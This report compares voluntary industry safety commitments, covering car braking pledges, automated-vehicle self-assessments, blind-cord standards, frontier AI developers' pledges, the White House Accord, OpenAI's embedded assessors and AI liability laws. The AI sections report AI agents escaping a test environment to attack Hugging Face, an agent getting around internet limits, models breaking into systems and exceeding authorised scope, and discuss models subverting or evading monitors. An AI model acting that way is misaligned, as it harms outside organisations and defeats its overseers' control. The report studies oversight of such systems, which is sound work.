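| Share of vehicles | More than 95% | All new light vehicles |
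| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | It cannot legally sell the vehicle |

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the two tests differ by more than their speeds do. A system that slows a car from 25 mph to 15 mph removes 64% of its energy. Slowing it by the same 10 mph from 62 mph removes only 30%, and the car still hits at 52 mph. Many systems do much better than the pledge required, but the yearly count did not record which ones.

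NHTSA estimated that its rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Nearly all new cars had automatic brakes by the time it issued the rule, so most of that benefit would have to come from better automatic brakes. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, puts the rule's cost at $354 million a year and its net benefit at $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

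Although carmakers had promised to fit automatic braking, their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025, arguing that available technology could hardly meet it. The association says cars built to the standard would brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers. The court suspended the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

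On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finishes the rulemaking, so the headline is premature. In the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

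The test results fit two explanations, and both may be true. Stopping a car from 62 mph without false alarms may be hard, as the carmakers say. The companies may also have had too little reason to work on it, because a car that stopped from 60 mph and one that only slowed by 10 mph in a low-speed test counted equally towards the pledge.

### Self-assessments for automated driving

NHTSA asked much less of companies developing automated driving systems, which do all of the driving without a human having to pay attention. American law lets a company put such a system on the road without NHTSA's approval as long as the vehicle meets existing safety standards, none of which covers how well the system drives.

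In 2017 guidance, NHTSA listed 12 priority safety areas and invited companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment describing how they addressed them. A company could cite industry practice, its own practice or "other appropriate methods". It also chose the format, layout and wording. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA* describes two formats that had emerged, a general safety page on the company's website and a printable, brochure-like publication.

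Twelve companies, including Waymo, Uber, Ford and Apple, had published a voluntary safety self-assessment by early 2019, according to NHTSA. By 2026 the index in NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* listed 26. The agency says that a listing is not an endorsement, and it removes links that stop working. The list is a poor guide to which companies have automated vehicles on the road. It still includes Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024, but not Tesla, which began a robotaxi service in 2025.

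Readers of these documents could learn how a company thinks about safety, and writing one may have made some companies organise their thinking. But companies did not have to give crash rates, vehicle numbers or test results, so readers could not tell from two self-assessments which company's vehicles were safer. More than seven years after the invitation, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) found "sparse public information about basic facts", including how many automated vehicles were operating and where, and that much of what the public knew came through the companies promoting the technology.

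### Mandatory crash reports

In 2021 NHTSA ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. Companies filed hundreds of reports on automated vehicles under the order, and the agency followed up on many of them. The agency publishes the reports, so researchers and journalists can look up a company's crashes without asking the company.

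The order carries penalties, unlike the self-assessments. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise signed a consent order in September 2024 and paid $1.5 million. In terms of the earlier model, the reporting order raised both the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught. A company that left such an incident out of a self-assessment would break no rule, so no similar case could arise.

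Crash reports are also limited because they arrive after somebody may already have been hurt, and crash counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. A company that reports five crashes in 1 million miles has two and a half times the crash rate of one that reports 20 in 10 million. According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, the Trump administration kept the order in 2025 but said it would remove duplicative requirements.

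### AV STEP, a scheme with an audit and a reward

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary scheme that would have collected what both the self-assessments and the crash reports lacked. It had nearly every part described at the start: registration, a third-party audit, continuing conditions and a regulatory incentive. Under AV STEP, as the agency called it, a company would have gone through the following steps:

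1. It hires an independent assessor, who checks whether it follows relevant industry standards and whether its managers have the staff, authority and procedures to run a safe operation.
2. The assessor also reviews its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place.
3. The company sends NHTSA the assessor's summary and explains what it did about each recommendation.
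4. NHTSA questions the company and the assessor, then sets conditions for taking part.
5. Once admitted, the company reports every quarter on miles driven, vehicles that staff had to recover from the road, and unplanned interruptions to automated driving. It also reports crashes and traffic offences as they happen.

NHTSA planned to publish much of this information.

The proposal went further than most voluntary schemes in protecting the assessor's independence. It ruled out assessors with a financial stake in the applicant, and fees that depended on the result. Assessors would have had to disclose any help they had given in developing the product, a conflict similar to that of the food-safety auditor at Jensen Farms, who had advised the farm. Applicants would also have had to disclose any other assessment they had started, so that NHTSA would notice if a company had replaced a critical assessor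 with a more lenient one. But the company would still have chosen and paid the assessor, and the proposal included nothing like the random assignment and repeat measurements that made auditors in Gujarat more accurate.

Even an honest assessor would have struggled to establish that a system was safe, because, as NHTSA acknowledged, there was little evidence that existing evaluation methods could ensure safety. The same problem applies to AI developers' safety frameworks. The assessment therefore concentrated on how carefully a company made decisions, and the agency warned that admission would not be "an assurance of safety". The quarterly reports mattered because they would have let NHTSA compare procedures that looked careful with what the company's vehicles did.

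#### Why the companies did not want it

AV STEP offered a new route to an exemption for vehicles that cannot meet the existing safety standards because they have no steering wheel or brake pedal. In December 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) welcomed the plan because it would remove the limit of 2,500 purpose-built automated vehicles that a company could operate at a time.

Three months later, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) said in formal comments on the conditions that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. It objected to tracking every postal code in which a vehicle drove, and wanted companies to report only the traffic offences for which police had issued a ticket. It doubted that independent assessors could do the work, and asked NHTSA to let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, as they already certify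 that their cars meet federal standards. It also wanted members to be exempt from state rules on automated vehicles, which would have been a much larger reward.

Some of these complaints were reasonable. A sudden jolt can mean that a vehicle avoided a child or that it reacted needlessly to a plastic bag, and a count of jolts doesn't distinguish the two. But self-certification would have removed what distinguished the scheme from the self-assessments.

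NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency had wanted to oversee a substantial volume of automated driving but concluded from the comments that few companies would join. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had seen the same weakness but asked for a mandatory programme.

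This looks like the participation paradox that Coglianese and Nash described at the EPA, except that NHTSA was also making exemptions easier to get outside AV STEP. Since April 2025 it had opened an existing exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States and simplified another. On the day it withdrew AV STEP, it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without a human driver. NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes rewriting such standards. A company that can get an exemption without an audit has little reason to volunteer for one. Most automated vehicles on the road already needed no exemption, so AV STEP offered their operators mainly publicity.

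NHTSA has since begun work on new safety guidance and performance standards for automated driving. If those standards become binding, they will fill the gap that AV STEP was meant to fill temporarily. Until then, the crash-reporting order is the main source of comparable federal information.

### Window-blind cords and the duty to defer

NHTSA chose to rely on voluntary action for brakes and automated vehicles, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods, often has to. Since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Act has required it to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own whenever complying with the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to comply substantially. To issue its own rule when a voluntary standard exists, the CPSC must find that one of these conditions isn't met, that the rule's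 benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that the rule is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk adequately.

The law makes sense where an industry can fix a problem quickly and cheaply. It also gives manufacturers something valuable, the deferral of a mandatory rule, in return for a standard they may write themselves. The law sets no numerical threshold for "adequately" or "substantially".

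Young children can strangle in a blind cord within minutes, often silently. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, published its first safety standard in 1996, which dealt mainly with the loops at the ends of pull cords. Children also died in the inner cords that run through the slats, so the association revised the standard in 2002 to deal with those. It made further revisions as other cords and designs turned out to be dangerous. In 2009 the CPSC and the industry announced a recall of about 50 million Roman and roll-up blinds.

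For most of this period, the standard allowed hanging cords and relied on warnings and safety devices, some of which worked only if a parent screwed them to the wall. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully and still sell a blind that would be dangerous in many homes. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described, and auditing would not have closed it.

Safety groups petitioned for a mandatory rule in 2013, and the CPSC began work on one in 2015. The association made its largest change in 2018, while that work was under way. Stock blinds, sold in ready-made sizes, could no longer have accessible cords longer than eight inches. Custom blinds, made to order, could keep their operating cords with some restrictions, even though a child can strangle on the cords of either kind.

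In 2022 the CPSC still estimated that about nine children aged five or younger died in window-covering cords each year. Some of these deaths involved old blinds, which can hang in a house for decades, so the figure doesn't show that the 2018 standard had failed. In November 2022 the agency accepted the industry's requirements for stock blinds and made them enforceable by law. It judged the voluntary standard inadequate for custom blinds and wrote a stricter rule for them.

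The association sued, and in September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule on custom blinds. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the court held that the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment on its injury data, had erred in weighing costs against benefits, and had set an arbitrary compliance date. The CPSC had taken more than 25 years to get from the first voluntary standard to its first rule on operating cords, and it lost half of that rule within a year.

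The association had meanwhile revised its standard again, barring free-hanging pull cords on custom blinds too from June 2024. The two revisions that removed the most cords both came while the agency was preparing to regulate, which suggests that the threat of regulation influenced the industry more than the standard-setting process did. Retailers may also have contributed, because IKEA had stopped selling corded blinds by 2016 and other large retailers had promised to do the same.

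### Why the results differed

The three industries made promises of very different kinds.

| Promise | Who wrote the test | What an outsider could count |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakes on more than 95% of vehicles | IIHS, whose funders pay for crashes | Each carmaker's share of equipped vehicles |
| A self-assessment covering 12 safety areas | Each company | Published documents |
| Blind cords with warnings and safety devices, before 2018 | The manufacturers' association | Compliant blinds, but not correctly installed devices |
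| Stock blinds without long accessible cords, from 2018 | The manufacturers' association | Blinds on sale with and without cords |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison, because the same author made both promises about the same product, and the second was more precise. Shoppers, retailers and regulators can all see whether a blind has a hanging cord. Because the voluntary requirement for stock blinds was so precise, the CPSC could make it law with little further argument. An industry can evidently write a strict standard for itself, at least when a regulator is about to impose one.

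How demanding a test is seems to depend mostly on who writes it. IIHS had a financial reason to want fewer crashes, whereas the blind makers had to pay to redesign their products but did not suffer the deaths themselves. The braking test was still easy compared with the later rule, probably because 20 companies had to agree to it. Companies do exactly what a precise promise requires, so a weak standard can spread quickly through an industry and then remain unchanged.

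Other differences could explain some of this. Automatic brakes help sell cars, while a company developing automated vehicles may lose an advantage by publishing its data. AV STEP is also a reason not to credit precision alone. Its reporting requirements were far more exact than the self-assessments, but companies could stay out if the requirements would have exposed them.

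## Voluntary pledges by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have promised governments that they will test their models, secure them and publish safety policies. These promises are harder to check than the carmakers' braking pledge, where the test was whether a car had automatic brakes. Most of the evidence about whether the developers have kept their promises comes from the developers themselves.

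### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), share information about dangers, label AI-generated audio and images, and protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

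Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between promises:

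| Promise | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies whose models produce them |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |
| Share information with governments (one indicator) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point |

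(The paper also gives 22.9% for weight security, but the company scores it lists fit only 17%.)

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and they ignored leaks and news reports. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. This matters most for weight security, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so some disclosure must be possible.

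Other companies got points without doing much. Companies whose models produced no audio or images could pass the labelling indicators automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

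The 53% therefore measures documentation, and the share of promises that companies kept could be higher or lower. Two researchers scored the documentation separately, agreed on 76% of the indicators, and attributed many of their disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

The audit also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because it has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. Part of its search covered company actions from the start of 2023, months before the first signatures, so it could include actions that predate the pledges. The 33/50 Program similarly credited companies with pollution cuts they had made before it existed.

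The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged about 40%. The July 2023 signatories also outscored those that came later, but they were the same six companies plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

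### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents made a more specific promise to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Under the British government's text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

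Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies that had done so in its 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so this part of the pledge is no longer voluntary for them.

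It's much harder to tell in advance whether a company will stop when it reaches one of its own thresholds, and the company can rewrite its framework first. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies heavily on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

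The argument for the change is reasonable. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, it loses ground and somebody else builds the dangerous model anyway. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, close competition raises s, the cost of changing practice, and a company may break a promise once keeping it costs too much. Admitting this in advance is more honest than breaking the promise later. But a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because a company is then most tempted to continue, and the new exception covers exactly that situation. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company without a lead.

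### What led developers to pause in 2026

Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the news led to a wave of similar admissions. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

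OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

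| Company and month | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the start of its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | The break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
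| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

These were changes in conduct, and they probably took up valuable time at the companies. The timing suggests that incidents caused most of them. OpenAI already had a safety framework in July, but neither the framework nor a good record of documentation prevented the attack. OpenAI had the highest score in the audit by Wang and colleagues, although none of the 30 indicators covered whether a company could contain its agents during testing.

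The framework may still have influenced what OpenAI did next. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach "critical", the highest risk level in its framework, for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). But OpenAI had learned less than three weeks earlier that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so it might have tightened its controls even without the framework.

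The shelved release is better evidence that safety testing can change a decision, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the model reached the public. However, OpenAI shelved the release soon after the September incident, when it was under heavy public pressure. A stronger test of a framework would be a pause with no recent incident, made only because a model had crossed a threshold.

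OpenAI and Anthropic also announced most of these pauses themselves. An outsider can see that a model has not been released, but can't easily tell which training runs a company has stopped. Both companies have since promised to give outside evaluators access, and OpenAI has also promised the White House that there will be outside checks.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

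1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the teams and auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

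The Accord has the same gap as ISO 14001. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A developer that planned to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions could pass by doing so, even if that was far too few. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies agreed to develop standards together.

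Auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires the auditors' findings to be published. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the Accord. The closest the text comes to threatening regulation is a remark that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The administration's AI task force later took a firmer tone. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

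*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House also declined to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, which it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding the framework is.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on some deadlines. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the White House announced them in a statement on X, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes parts of the statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies will coordinate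 through the Frontier Model Forum.

The technical controls have no deadline. The companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for them by the end of December, according to the fuller quotation of the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The companies could therefore meet every deadline with appointments, meetings and documents. A serious programme would begin with the same steps, so meeting the deadlines won't show whether the companies have changed how they monitor their models. The auditors' findings might show this, if anyone outside the companies sees them.

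### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested, so its behaviour in a final test can be misleading. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

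An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

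On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro, on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see and whom they can question |
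| METR | Assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms agreed with OpenAI, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

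OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The programme also goes further than the Accord, because the assessors can publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

#### What Apollo can see and publish

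Apollo is assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that they do not do so in demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. It plans to publish two reports.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

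Apollo Research regards its right to explain such limits as essential, and this right makes the arrangement more credible because Apollo can tell readers where it could not look. Finding no sign of subversion would mean little if Apollo had been unable to look where subversion was most likely. The restriction on evidence from staff may still keep important facts out of the reports, particularly those known only to an employee.

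Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees help an evaluator find blind spots. In OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, employees told GAO that managers had pressured workers not to report injuries. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. The assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, which may discourage employees who want to raise a concern privately. Von Arx also said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

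OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

Time is another limit. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the July attack, they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Four months should allow Apollo's team to do more of the checking themselves.

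#### The dispute in December

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. If so, Apollo would struggle to assess the claim about internal use, which requires records of what models did after training.

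Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing negotiations. Chen said the assessors have the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

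OpenAI also chose its own assessors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. An assessor that complains publicly about a client risks losing future work. Apollo complained anyway, which is some evidence of its independence, but it still has an incentive to keep OpenAI happy.

Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access is stronger than the terms OpenAI has given Apollo, but Altman's promise sounded just as strong in September. A fair comparison of the two programmes would need to consider their detailed terms, including which staff the evaluators may question, what each company may withhold and who decides what to publish.

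### California's complaint against OpenAI

In mid-November, California sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents, as announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. It has yet to prove these allegations in court.

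Much of the case concerns an alleged gap between OpenAI's stated safety practices and its actual ones. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The complaint alleges that the company removed protections during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

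The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, since "loss of control" could cover both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that attacked another company. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

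OpenAI disputes the general charge that its safety commitment exists only on paper. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had put safety into practice, according to Infobae. The company can also point to the pauses, the shelved release and the outside assessors. But most of these came after the July attack, so they don't rebut the allegation about how OpenAI tested its models beforehand.

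The incidents alone don't prove decoupling either. A company can follow its procedures and still lose control of an agent if the procedures are inadequate. To show that OpenAI's practice differed from its assurances, California will need internal evidence, such as records of who was monitoring the tests and what they did about the warnings. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over those records, the case could provide better evidence of the company's conduct than an audit of its published documents.

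## Laws that reward or enforce AI developers' own commitments

A developer that breaks its promises under the White House Accord faces no penalty. Some governments have gone further, with laws that reward companies for joining a scheme or following a recognised standard, or fine them for departing from their own published safety policies. The table shows the main laws as of December 2026.

| Law | What a developer does | Who checks | What it gains | What it risks |
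|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | May hire a verification organisation that the state has designated | That organisation | A court can consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm | Nothing for staying out |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | May sign the code, but must meet the Act's duties either way | The European Commission | An accepted way of showing compliance | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
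| Texas's AI governance act | May follow a recognised risk framework | The state attorney general | A defence for violations it discovers itself | Up to $200,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | Must publish a safety framework and follow it | The state, without a required audit | Nothing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Must do the same and undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires, and the state | Nothing | Up to $1 million at first, then $3 million |

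### How California's safe harbour shrank

SB 813 began as a true safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 draft. Under that draft, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield".

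The liability shield also covered companies that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to weaken the protection, and later drafts weakened it again (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

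| Version | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | Certification is a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took due care, but contrary evidence can overcome this |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set rules by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A verification organisation may take payment at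 market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

A small legal reward therefore remains. The law makes it relevant that an audit took place under a recognised standard, whatever the audit found. A developer could cite an audit that went badly, although the injured person could presumably cite its findings too. The reward may not be new. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 draft, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards.

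The original defence would have been worth most to the least careful companies. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a careless developer has a 60% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit and a careful one has a 10% chance. A complete defence would save the careless developer $6 million on average and the careful one $1 million. If an audit under the signed law lowers either developer's chance of losing by three percentage points, it saves that developer $300,000 on average. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, the reward B is now so small that few developers have a reason to join, even if only on paper.

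### Rules for the auditors

California passed a companion law, AB 1405, to regulate AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits the law covers. The public can report auditors for misconduct, and the state can remove dishonest auditors from the registry and refer their cases to the attorney general.

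Auditors may not examine a company if they have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An early draft also barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Neither California law adopts the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more accurate, including the change in who selects the auditor. Verification organisations under SB 813 must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to publish what they find at any company. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell a strict organisation from a lenient one.

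### Protection for following a framework

As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" without requiring an outside certifier. These harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a transparency report.

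The bill lists the subjects a protocol must cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum standard for them. A developer that kept a promise to test for one day would have the same protection as one that kept a promise to test for six months. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

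Texas offers much narrower protection. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI systems with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, or with another recognised framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through testing or user feedback.

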